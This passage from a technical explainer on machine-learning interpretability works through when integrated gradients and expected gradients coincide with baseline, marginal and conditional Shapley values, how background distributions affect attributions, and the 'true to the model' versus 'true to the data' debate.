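Linear models belong to the class because they are additive. Their gradients are constant, but expected gradients can equal Shapley values without this property. Equality requires only that the gradient's average along the diagonal, times the feature's change, equal the average effect of switching the feature on. Multilinear functions meet this condition even though their gradients vary.

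A linear function of ten features has 11 coefficients, while a multilinear function has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, one for each corner of the box. If every feature differs between baseline and input, some multilinear function fits any set of predictions at the corners. A multilinear model can therefore have interactions of any strength, order and sign without causing integrated gradients and Shapley values to disagree. For other models, the Shapley value still depends only on the corners, so it equals integrated gradients applied to the multilinear function that matches the model there. Any gap between the model's own integrated gradients and its Shapley values comes entirely from the difference between the model and that function inside the box.

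Some formulas in everyday use belong to the class exactly. Sun and Sundararajan list several:

- an advertiser's spending, as clicks times cost per click
- a portfolio's return, as the sum over asset classes of the weight times the return
- a basketball team's points, as the sum over players of games, minutes per game, attempts per minute and scoring rate multiplied together

In the portfolio case, standard performance attribution leaves a leftover term, the change in weight times the change in return. Both methods split this term equally between the two changes.

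Whether a model is multilinear plus additive depends on how its features are expressed. Changing units or zero points, as when standardising inputs, has no effect, but taking logarithms does. If the shop's model receives the logarithms $u_1 = \ln x_1$ and $u_2 = \ln x_2$, the same prediction becomes $e^{u_1 + u_2}$, which is not multilinear plus additive. For the weekday baseline, integrated gradients now gives the customers 8.06 and the spend 5.94. The Shapley value still gives 8 and 6, because the hybrid points describe the same days as before. Sun and Sundararajan note that the Shapley value stays the same under any increasing transformation of the features.

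Agreement between the methods also does not show that the features were well chosen. In another of their examples, an advertiser buys 100 search clicks at \$1 each and 100 content clicks at \$0.01 each. Both prices then double, and the number of content clicks rises to 10,000. Spending rises by \$299. With the two kinds of click as separate features, the price increases account for about \$150 of the rise. With only total clicks and average price as features, the average price falls, and this change accounts for about −\$2,397. Both formulas are multilinear, so integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree perfectly in each case, but the −\$2,397 would mislead anyone asking whether the price increases raised spending.

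### Agreement at a single pair of points

For one baseline and one input, the class of functions that match is wider. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), where Owen is the statistician Art Owen, give such a class in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*. They first rescale every feature so that it is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{x_i^{*} - x'_i},$$

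where $x^{*}$ is the explained input and $x$ can be any point in the box. Their theorem concerns a product over some set $u$ of features that applies the same function $h$ to each:

$$f(z) = \prod_{j \in u} h(z_j).$$

Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value agree on every such product. The function $h$ can be any differentiable or continuous piecewise linear curve.

The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping two features in $u$ leaves the product unchanged, so the Shapley value gives them equal shares. On the diagonal all the rescaled features are equal, so their partial derivatives are equal and integrated gradients gives them equal shares too. Completeness then fixes each share at

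$$\frac{h(1)^{|u|} - h(0)^{|u|}}{|u|}.$$

By linearity, the match extends to sums of these products, and each term can have a different $h$. Hama and colleagues give the example $x_1 x_2 + e^{x_1}e^{x_2} + \cos x_1 \cos x_2$, for a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. Their printed formula has no coefficients on the products, but linearity allows any coefficients, positive or negative. Without coefficients, the formula could not produce $-z_1 z_2$, because each product $h(z_1)h(z_2)$ is a square when $z_1 = z_2$ and cannot be negative there.

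If terms can have coefficients, the class includes every multilinear function. Rescaling keeps such a function multilinear, and each of its terms is a constant times a product of some $z_j$, so the theorem applies with $h(z) = z$. This gives a second proof of the match, without integrals over random groups. The symmetry argument also covers terms that are not written as products, if swapping their features leaves them unchanged. The cube meets this condition when the input is $(1, 1)$, but when the input is $(5, 1)$ it becomes $(5z_1 + z_2)^3$ after rescaling, which is not symmetric.

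Hama and colleagues present their condition as sufficient, not necessary, and describe the interactions it covers as "quite special". A small change in the input can make integrated gradients and the Shapley value differ. For $f = e^{x_1}e^{x_2}$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, both methods give each feature 3.19. For the input $(1, 2)$, integrated gradients gives 6.36 and 12.72, while the Shapley value gives 7.21 and 11.88. Changing the baseline has the same effect, because the rescaling depends on the distance between baseline and input in each feature. Those distances vary across the examples in a background dataset, so a term that is symmetric for one baseline is usually not symmetric for another.

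## What averaging over a distribution changes

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from $D$. The marginal Shapley value likewise averages baseline Shapley values over $D$, as Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove from the linearity of the Shapley value. The gap between the two is therefore an average of single-baseline gaps. If $X$ is a baseline drawn at random from $D$, and $\phi_i(x, X)$ is the Shapley value with that baseline, then

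$$\text{gap}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, X) - \phi_i(x, X)\bigr].$$

This average can be zero because the bracket is zero for every baseline, in which case expected gradients and Shapley values still agree when the background distribution changes. It can also be zero because positive and negative brackets cancel, and then the two usually stop agreeing when the background distribution changes.

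### Models in the class agree for every background

If the model is multilinear plus additive, the bracket is zero for every baseline, so its average is zero for every $D$ for which the averages exist. This holds however the features are jointly distributed in $D$, whether they are independent, strongly correlated, or exact copies of one another.

Dependence does change the attributions, but it changes both methods' attributions equally. Take the product $f = x_1 x_2$ and a background in which both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The average background prediction is $\mathbb{E}[X_1 X_2] = \rho$, so the two attributions must sum to $x_1 x_2 - \rho$. With only one feature switched on, the average prediction is $x_1\,\mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0$ or $x_2\,\mathbb{E}[X_1] = 0$. The marginal Shapley value of the first feature is therefore

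$$\tfrac12(0 - \rho) + \tfrac12(x_1 x_2 - 0) = \tfrac12(x_1 x_2 - \rho).$$

The slope with respect to the first feature is the value of the second, which averages $(x_2 + X_2)/2$ along the line. Expected gradients therefore averages $(x_1 - X_1)(x_2 + X_2)/2$. Expanding the product and taking expectations gives $(x_1 x_2 - \rho)/2$ again.

The same reasoning applies to a finite sample. If an analyst uses the same 100 background rows for both methods, $D$ is the uniform distribution over those rows, and a model in the class gets identical attributions from both. Any difference comes from approximating the integral along each line or from sampling the orders of the features. If the two methods use different samples of rows, the attributions can differ even for a linear model.

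### What agreement requires of the model

Whether agreement requires a model in the class depends on what "coincide" means. Under the strictest meaning, the two methods agree for every input and every background distribution $D$, and membership in the class is necessary as well as sufficient. It is necessary because $D$ may put all its weight on a single point, so the methods must agree for every pair of baseline and input, which is the hypothesis of Sun and Sundararajan's Theorem 4.4.

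Ruling out single-point backgrounds would not enlarge the class. Suppose a smooth model has a positive gap at some input and baseline. The gap varies continuously with the baseline, so it stays positive for all baselines close enough to that one. The average gap over a background spread across this neighbourhood is then also positive.

A weaker meaning is agreement for one input and every background. This is what matters to someone who has a single prediction to explain and has not settled on a comparison group. For polynomials there is an exact condition, which comes from expanding the model around the explained input $x$ instead of the baseline:

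$$f(z) = \sum_m a_m \prod_j (z_j - x_j)^{m_j}.$$

Here $z$ is any point at which we evaluate the model, and each $m$ is a list of exponents. Consider one monomial that contains $k$ features and whose exponents add up to $|m|$. It is zero at the explained input, and at the baseline $X$ its value is

$$B = \prod_j (X_j - x_j)^{m_j}.$$

At position $t$ on the line from baseline to input, every deviation has shrunk by the factor $1 - t$, so the monomial equals $(1-t)^{|m|}B$. Integrated gradients divides its total change, $-B$, in proportion to the exponents, which gives feature $i$ the amount $-(m_i/|m|)B$. In the Shapley calculation, the monomial becomes zero as soon as any one of its features switches to its explained value. Each feature is the first to switch in $1/k$ of the orders, so it receives $-B/k$. Subtracting, and averaging over $D$, gives

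$$\text{gap}_i(x) = \sum_{m\,:\,m_i > 0} a_m\left(\frac1k - \frac{m_i}{|m|}\right)\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_j (X_j - x_j)^{m_j}\Bigr].$$

The gap is zero for every $D$ only if the sum is zero at every baseline. A polynomial that is zero everywhere has only zero coefficients, so every monomial in the expansion must have $m_i = |m|/k$ for each of its features, which means that its features all have the same exponent.

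The function $(z_1 - x_1)^2(z_2 - x_2)^2$ meets this condition at $x$, although it is not multilinear plus additive. When $x = (0, 0)$, the function is $z_1^2 z_2^2$, and both methods give each feature $-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[X_1^2 X_2^2]$ for any background. The agreement is specific to that input, because expanding $z_1^2 z_2^2$ around $(1, 0)$ produces the term $2(z_1 - 1)z_2^2$, which has unequal exponents. If the background features are independent standard normal variables, the first feature's gap at $(1, 0)$ is $-\tfrac13$.

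Requiring this condition at every input again restricts $f to the class of multilinear plus additive functions. The coefficient of $(z_i - x_i)^2(z_j - x_j)$ in the expansion is half of $\partial^3 f/\partial x_i^2\,\partial x_j$ at $x$. This coefficient must be zero because the term has unequal exponents, so the third derivative must be zero at every $x$. That is true exactly when $f$ is multilinear plus additive.

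### A model with a squared feature

The simplest model outside the class shows what averaging does to a gap. Let $f = x_1^2 x_2$, which is the earlier example $x_1 x_2^2$ with its features exchanged. Averaging its single-baseline gap over $D$ gives

$$\text{gap}_1 = \frac16\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1 - X_1)^2(x_2 - X_2)\bigr], \qquad \text{gap}_2 = -\,\text{gap}_1.$$

Suppose the background features are independent standard normal variables and the explained input is $(1, 1)$. The average background prediction is 0, so the attributions must sum to 1. The average prediction is $1 \times \mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0$ with only the first feature switched on, and $\mathbb{E}[X_1^2] \times 1 = 1$ with only the second. Switching on the first feature therefore never changes the average, and the marginal Shapley value is $(0, 1)$. The expectation in the gap formula is $2 \times 1 = 2$, so the gap is $\tfrac13$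 and expected gradients gives $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$.

The two methods disagree here about whether the first feature contributed anything. For a general input, the same calculation gives

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | $x_2(2x_1^2 - 1)/3$ | $x_2(x_1^2 + 1)/3$ |
| Marginal Shapley value | $x_2(x_1^2 - 1)/2$ | $x_2(x_1^2 + 1)/2$ |

The second feature's expected-gradients attribution is two-thirds of its Shapley value at every input. For the first feature, even the sign can differ: at $(0.8, 1)$, expected gradients gives $0.09$ and the marginal Shapley value is $-0.18$. The Shapley value is negative because $0.8^2 = 0.64$ is below the background average of $x_1^2$, which is 1. Expected gradients weights the slope with respect to $x_1$ by the values of $x_2$ along the path to the input, and those values grow along with $x_1$.

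The two averages converge to different numbers as the number of draws grows, so more background examples would reduce the sampling error but not this difference.

For a model in the class, dependence between the features could not create a gap. Here it changes the size of one. If the background features are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, expanding the expectation gives

$$\text{gap}_1 = \frac{x_1^2 x_2 + x_2 + 2\rho x_1}{6}.$$

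The marginal Shapley value does not depend on $\rho$. Each hybrid point takes only one feature from the background, and the average background prediction $\mathbb{E}[X_1^2 X_2]$ is zero for every correlation, because flipping the signs of both features leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Expected gradients does depend on $\rho$, because at interior points of the line both features are blends of their input and background values. At the input $(1, 1)$ the attributions are as follows.

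| Correlation $\rho$ | Expected gradients | Marginal Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.17, 0.83 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0, 1 |

So independence does not make the two methods agree here, and of the five correlations in the table, only a perfect negative one does.

### Agreement by cancellation

The match at $\rho = -1$ is a coincidence of this particular input and background, and no property of the model or the method would preserve it for a different input. At $\rho = -1$, every baseline has the form $(b, -b)$ and gives a gap of $(1-b)^2(1+b)/6$ for the first feature. This gap is positive for $b > -1$, which covers about 84% of baselines, and negative for the other 16%. The negative gaps are larger on average, and the two groups cancel exactly.

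For other correlations, the gap vanishes along the curve

$$x_2 = -\frac{2\rho x_1}{1 + x_1^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ the curve passes through $(2, -0.4)$, where both methods give $(-0.6, -1)$. At $(2, 0.4)$, expected gradients gives $(1.27, 0.33)$ and the marginal Shapley value gives $(0.6, 1)$. An input drawn at random has no chance of lying exactly on the curve, but the two methods differ only slightly at inputs near it. A comparison on a few hand-picked predictions could easily include such inputs.

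Averaging over baselines can hide large attributions as well as gaps between methods. Merrick and Taly explain a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. The hour of day has a mean attribution of only 3 rentals, yet it has the largest absolute attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with single baselines. Its contributions cancel in the mean because some baselines are at busier hours and others at quieter ones. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread across baselines before relying on the mean. The same check works for the gap, since two methods that agree on average but differ widely at individual baselines agree only because their differences cancel.

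Testing many inputs against one background is stronger evidence than testing one input, but it still does not establish that the model is in the class. For a background consisting of the single point $(0, 0)$, the function $x_1^2 x_2^2$ is already a counterexample, because the two methods agree on it at every input. There are counterexamples for spread-out backgrounds too. Let the background features be independent standard normal variables, and take

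$$f = x_1^3 x_2^3 - \tfrac35\bigl(x_1^3 x_2 + x_1 x_2^3\bigr).$$

Every power in this function is odd, so any term with a feature left at its background value averages to zero. The marginal Shapley value therefore gives each feature half of every term. For expected gradients, we need the average of each power at position $t$ on the line:

$$\mu_1(t, x) = tx, \qquad \mu_3(t, x) = t^3x^3 + 3t(1-t)^2x.$$

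Since the features are independent, the first feature's attribution for $x_1^p x_2^q$ is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mu_p}{\partial t}(t, x_1)\,\mu_q(t, x_2)\,dt.$$

Evaluating the integral and subtracting the Shapley value gives these gaps for the first feature:

| Term | Gap |
|---|---|
| $x_1^3 x_2^3$ | $\tfrac{3}{20}(x_1^3 x_2 - x_1 x_2^3)$ |
| $x_1^3 x_2$ | $\tfrac14(x_1^3 x_2 - x_1 x_2)$ |
| $x_1 x_2^3$ | $\tfrac14(x_1 x_2 - x_1 x_2^3)$ |

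The last two add up to $\tfrac14(x_1^3 x_2 - x_1 x_2^3)$, and three-fifths of that sum is the gap of the first term. The methods therefore agree on this function at every input, although the function fails the derivative test. The match depends on the variance of the background. If it were 2 instead of 1, the coefficient would have to be $\tfrac65$.

### Averages over the dataset

Analysts often summarise attributions over a dataset to find which features a model relies on. If they average signed attributions and draw both the explained inputs and the baselines from $D$, every feature's average is zero under both methods, whatever the model.

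The reason is that exchanging the input and the baseline reverses every attribution. For integrated gradients, the line is the same but the feature's change has the opposite sign:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = -\,\mathrm{IG}_i(x', x).$$

For the baseline Shapley value, suppose feature $i$ switches on after the features in $S$. If the input and baseline are exchanged, the same two hybrid points occur when $i$ switches on after all the other features outside $S$, but the change in output has the opposite sign. The two groups, of sizes $s$ and $n - 1 - s$, have equal Shapley weights, so the baseline Shapley value also changes sign. When the input and baseline are independent draws from the same distribution, each ordered pair is as likely as its reverse, so the average attribution is zero.

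In a simulation in *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026), expected gradients has a mean signed attribution of 0.00 for both features of the model $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, using a million standard normal inputs. Hentschel attributes the zeros to the symmetry of the feature distribution, but a skewed distribution would give zeros too. A study that compared expected gradients with Shapley values by their signed averages would find perfect agreement for any model, so the agreement would not be evidence that the two methods give the same attributions for individual inputs.

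Mean absolute values do not have this defect. In Hentschel's simulation they are 1.78 and 0.80, and since the model is additive, the marginal Shapley value would give the same numbers. For $x_1^2 x_2$ with independent standard normal features, they differ:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 0.457 | 0.532 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 0.386 | 0.798 |

The two features are nearly equally important under expected gradients, but the second is about twice as important as the first under the marginal Shapley value. Such a comparison needs precise attributions for each input because, as Hentschel points out, noise in the individual estimates raises the mean of their absolute values.

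### Choosing the background distribution

So far we have taken $D$ as given. In practice someone chooses it, and that choice determines both the total that the two methods divide among the features and how they divide it.

Merrick and Taly argue that the choice of distribution should follow from a question that compares the prediction with those for a stated group. In their example, a model that estimates whether a borrower will default gives a rejected applicant with a high income a score of 0.28. The average score is 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for accepted applicants. The marginal Shapley values of credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio round to zero when the comparison is with all applicants, but are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it is with accepted applicants. The number of recently opened accounts has the largest attribution in both cases, but only the comparison with accepted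 applicants would show the applicant that the other three features also contributed.

A background can also hold features fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the baseline the applicant's own values for anything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Both methods then attribute zero to age, and the explanation covers only features the applicant could change.

Unrealistic backgrounds can produce attributions that have little to do with the data. In another of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When the baselines come from a uniform distribution over all possible values, capital gains receive −0.79, almost the entire attribution. Like more than 90% of the people in the dataset, the person has no capital gains, but a uniform draw almost never produces exactly zero.

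Several recent proposals replace the full training distribution with part of it. Hentschel asks why the model predicts this value instead of a neutral one, and defines the neutral prediction as the average outcome or, for a classifier, the overall class proportions. The method gives most weight to training examples whose predictions are close to neutral. *FRInGe* (2026) instead defines a reference without information as one for which the model predicts all classes with equal probability (maximum entropy). For a scan classifier with tumours in 10% of its data, the neutral probability of a tumour is 10% under Hentschel's definition and 50% under *FRInGe*'s.

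*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of tissue slides, draws its baselines from the opposite class, so a slide with a tumour is compared with patches from slides without one. It avoids sampling from the whole dataset because many baselines would then belong to the same class as the input and reveal little about what separates the classes. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) replaces the equal weights in expected gradients with weights that depend on the input being explained.

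For models in the class, expected gradients equal Shapley values under any of these choices, because the two are equal for each baseline. For other models, changing the background changes both attributions and the gap between them. The options compare as follows for $x_1^2 x_2$ with independent standard normal features and the input $(1, 1)$.

| Background | Total | Expected gradients | Marginal Shapley value |
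|---|---|---|---|
| The mean example, (0, 0) | 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| All examples | 1 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| Examples with a neutral prediction | 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Examples with a negative prediction | 1.80 | 0.60, 1.20 | 0, 1.80 |

The neutral prediction here is 0. Because $x_1^2$ is flat near zero, nearly all examples with a prediction close to 0 have $x_1$ close to 0. In the limit, as predictions approach 0, every baseline has $x_1 = 0$ and a value of $x_2$ that is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives the same averages as the mean example. In this case the background matters more than the method. Changing the background from all examples to neutral ones moves the first feature's Shapley value by 0.50, while switching from the Shapley value to expected gradients, with all examples as the background, moves the feature's attribution by 0.33.

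As baselines approach the explained input, the gap between the two methods usually shrinks much faster than the total attribution. An analyst could therefore make the methods agree more closely by comparing each input only with similar examples, but the attributions would then explain a smaller difference in the model's output.

A background that depends on the model or the input also changes how attributions combine. Under Hentschel's method, two models generally have different neutral examples, so the attributions for their sum need not equal the sum of their attributions. The average signed attributions over the data are also no longer zero, because the explained inputs and the baselines no longer come from the same distribution. In Hentschel's simulation, these averages are 0.44 and −0.44.

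*RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full dataset as the background makes little difference if the two have similar distributions, and that the serious distortions come from skewed or deliberately manipulated backgrounds. The loan example is consistent with this, since the accepted applicants are a strongly selected group.

Benchmarks can't determine which background is right for a Shapley value. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) tested 15 attribution methods on image classifiers, including one that uses random noise instead of training images as baselines. Averaging over 16 noise baselines scored better than expected gradients on all nine of their measures, including how quickly a prediction collapses after the highest-ranked pixels are removed. Some of the advantage may come from extra computation, since the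 16 baselines used 1,600 integration steps per image, compared with a nominal 100 for most other methods. With one noise baseline and 100 steps, the noise method was better than expected gradients on six measures and worse on three. They did not measure distance from Shapley values, and changing the baselines from images to noise changes which marginal Shapley value expected gradients would be approximating.

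Shortcuts that save computation can also change the background. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish sampling rows from the training data, which approximates the Shapley value for the training distribution, from replacing the data with k-means cluster centres, which defines a different $D$ and so a different Shapley value. They found that cluster centres made repeated explanations more stable, but that these could differ sharply from explanations based on the full training data. The mean example in the table above is an extreme case, since it is what k-means returns with a single cluster. It always gives each feature 0.50, whereas the marginal Shapley value over all examples is $(0, 1)$.

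Sampling rows at random does not change the quantity being estimated, but it adds noise. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, two runs of the same explainer on the same credit decision shared none of their top three features. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) proposes compressing the background data before computing explanations, using kernel thinning, an existing technique that selects a small set of rows that represents the whole distribution better than a random sample of the same size. Hwang and colleagues found that such compression could bring the attributions closer together in size, but that feature rankings remained about as unstable as with random sampling.

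## Dependent features and conditional Shapley values

Independence of the features under $D$ matters only if expected gradients are meant to equal the conditional Shapley value as well as the marginal one. Most real features are dependent, and researchers disagree about which value an explanation should report in that case.

### Why independence makes the two games equal

In their Lemma 4.8, Sundararajan and Najmi prove that independence makes the marginal and conditional games equal. For any group $S$ of present features,

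$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S}) \mid x'_S = x_S\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The first equality holds because the expression in brackets depends only on the absent features, and by independence, conditioning on the present features does not change the distribution of the absent ones. The second holds because the hybrid point is $x'$ when $x'_S = x_S$. Every group therefore has the same worth in both games, so the Shapley values are equal for any model. If the model is also multilinear plus additive, expected gradients gives the same values.

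Independence alone does not make expected gradients equal conditional Shapley values for a model outside that class. With independent features, the earlier example $x_1^2 x_2$ has conditional Shapley values $(0, 1)$ at the input $(1, 1)$, the same as its marginal values, but expected gradients gives $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$.

Zero correlation also does not guarantee that the marginal and conditional Shapley values agree. Let $X_1$ be standard normal, let $X_2 = X_1^2$, and explain the prediction of $f = x_2$ at $(2, 4)$. The first feature determines the second, but their correlation is zero, so a correlation matrix would not reveal the dependence. The average prediction is 1, so the attributions must sum to 3. The marginal Shapley value is $(0, 3)$. In the conditional game, knowing either feature raises the expected prediction from 1 to 4, so the Shapley value is $(1.5, 1.5)$.

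### A linear model with correlated features

Now let both features be standard normal and jointly normal with correlation 0.8, and explain $f = x_1$ at $(1, 1)$. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ everywhere and the average baseline is $(0, 0)$, so expected gradients gives $(1, 0)$, as does the marginal Shapley value. In the conditional game, the second feature has some worth alone, because $\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = 1] = 0.8$. The worth is 0 with no features known, 1 with only the first, 0.8 with only the second, and 1 with both. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

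$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.4.$$

The model never uses the second feature, which nevertheless receives 40% of the credit. For a general linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ with the same kind of background and correlation $\rho$, the calculation gives

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2).$$

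The first term is the marginal Shapley value. The second is the credit that correlation transfers between the two features, so the other feature's attribution changes by the opposite amount. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, study a model with coefficients 1, 2 and 3 at the input $(1, 1, 1)$. If only the last two features are correlated, the formula gives them attributions of $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, which both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

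The attributions of 0.6 and 0.4 are averages over the two orders in which the features can become known. If $x_1$ becomes known first, the attributions are $(1, 0)$, and if $x_2$ does, they are $(0.2, 0.8)$. Asymmetric Shapley values, which *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes for high-dimensional gene data, use only the orders that fit a known causal structure. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, only the second order remains, so the attributions are $(0.2, 0.8)$.

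Another option, suggested by Chen and colleagues, is to rewrite the model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the marginal and conditional values agree. But the same ambiguity arises in choosing the factors. If we write $x_2 = 0.8x_1 + 0.6z$, with $z$ independent of $x_1$, the first feature gets all the credit. We can equally write $x_1 = 0.8x_2 + 0.6w$, which gives 0.8 to $x_2$ and 0.2 to $w$.

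*RelShap* uses dependence in one direction only. Suppose a linear model has two features, and the second is a known function of the first. The method infers the second feature from the first but not the reverse, so half of the second feature's marginal attribution moves to the first.

### Agreement without independence

The two Shapley values can be equal even when the features are dependent. In the linear formula above, the transfer is zero whenever $\beta_2 x_1 = \beta_1 x_2$, which holds for $x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ whatever the correlation. A more surprising example is the product $x_1 x_2$, explained at the input $(1, 1)$, when the background is $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$ with equal probability, so that each feature determines the other.

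| Features present | Worth in the marginal game | Worth in the conditional game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The first feature to join adds 0 in the marginal game and ½ in the conditional game, and the second adds the rest of the ½ total. Each feature joins first in half of the orders, so both games give Shapley values of $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. Expected gradients gives the same values, because it averages the ½ that each feature gets from the baseline $(0, 0)$ with the 0 that each gets from $(1, 1)$.

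Sarpong and Commey write in their survey that the two games yield different Shapley values in all cases except independence. As a statement about each model and input, this example refutes it. It is correct if it means that only independence guarantees agreement for every model. To see this with two features, take a model $g(x_2)$ that ignores the first. The first feature's marginal value is zero, and its conditional value is

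$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(X_2) \mid X_1 = x_1] - \mathbb{E}[g(X_2)]\bigr).$$

This is zero for every $g$ and every $x_1$ only if the features are independent.

The model $x_1 x_2$ with the background of $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ is the earlier example in which drawing each feature independently, and so replacing $D$ by the product of its marginals, raises the total from 0.5 to 0.75. The average prediction falls to ¼, while the worth of each single feature stays at ½ in the marginal game. Each feature now receives

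$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac38.$$

The features are independent under the new background, so all three methods give $(\tfrac38, \tfrac38)$. They also agreed on $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ under the original background.

### Setting an input or observing it

The main argument for the marginal game is causal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers that someone enters into the model. Those numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the real features may be. To find out what an input contributes, we should set it to a value and leave the others alone. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do$ means setting a variable instead of observing it, the expected output is

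$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr],$$

which is the worth of $S$ in the marginal game. In the correlated example, observing that the second feature is 1 raises our expectation of the first to 0.8. Entering a 1 in the second column of the model's input leaves the first column as it was.

On the causal reading, the marginal Shapley value does not assume that features are independent, though it is often described that way, as in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* and *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). The absent features keep their joint distribution, including any dependence among themselves, and the intervention breaks only their link with the present features. Independence becomes an assumption when someone wants the conditional value and computes the marginal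 one as an approximation, as Lundberg and Lee did when they introduced SHAP. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the software computed the right quantity but the theory behind it was wrong, and they object to attempts to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

Their experiments add little to the argument. They fitted linear models to simulated normal features and to smartphone sensor data, then compared marginal and conditional Shapley values with a "true" attribution of $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the coefficient of $x_j$. The marginal values had much smaller errors. But for a linear model, that attribution is the marginal Shapley value, so the test measures how far the conditional values are from the marginal ones and cannot show which is preferable.

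The causal argument is stronger on the example $f = x_1$, where conditional values give credit to the second feature even though the model ignores it. This seems to violate Shapley's dummy axiom. The axiom holds for the conditional game, where adding the second feature to the empty group changes the value, but it fails for the model, which is what most users care about. In a diabetes model that Sundararajan and Najmi trained, seven of the ten features had no effect on the output, yet all seven received nonzero conditional attributions. They warn that such attributions could lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it was required to leave out.

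### Staying near the data

Critics of the marginal game object that it can evaluate the model at unrealistic inputs. If height and weight are strongly related, combining one person's height with another's weight may describe nobody. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that a neural network's output at such points is uncontrolled because training never constrained it there. The data manifold is the region of input space that realistic examples occupy.

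Frye and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a known answer. Each normal example had 20 features that were noisy readings of a single hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features were centred on the opposite value. A detector classified every example correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to those five features. The marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. The conditional values had a far lower error rate. The hybrid points explain the difference, since mixing two normal examples with different hidden values can create an outlier. The comparison favours the conditional method in one respect, because Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data, which an analyst would normally have to estimate.

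Second, they argue that a developer can manipulate marginal values. They trained a network to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for any change in output when only sex changed. The fine-tuned network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal attribution to sex dropped to zero, while the conditional attributions stayed similar.

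The effect extends to expected gradients. With the background of $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ give identical predictions on all the data. But at $(1, 1)$, expected gradients and marginal Shapley values are both $(\tfrac12, 0)$ for the first model and $(0, \tfrac12)$ for the second, while the conditional Shapley values are $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ for either model.

Whether that is a strength depends on what the auditor wants to know. Conditional values can show that a model's predictions still vary with sex through other features, but they cannot distinguish a model that uses the sex column from one that uses only its correlates. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) add in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that conditional values can also be manipulated, even when computed accurately. If the explained input has a rare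 combination of values, conditioning on it leaves only rare examples, and a developer can change the model's output on those examples with little effect on its measured accuracy. Their proposed compromise uses both the model's output and the density of the data, but it gives up some of the axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi require.

### "True to the model" and "true to the data"

Chen and colleagues argue that each value suits a different purpose. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants attributions that are true to the model, because the model made the decision. A biologist looking for the genes behind a disease uses the model only to study the disease, and so wants attributions that are true to the data.

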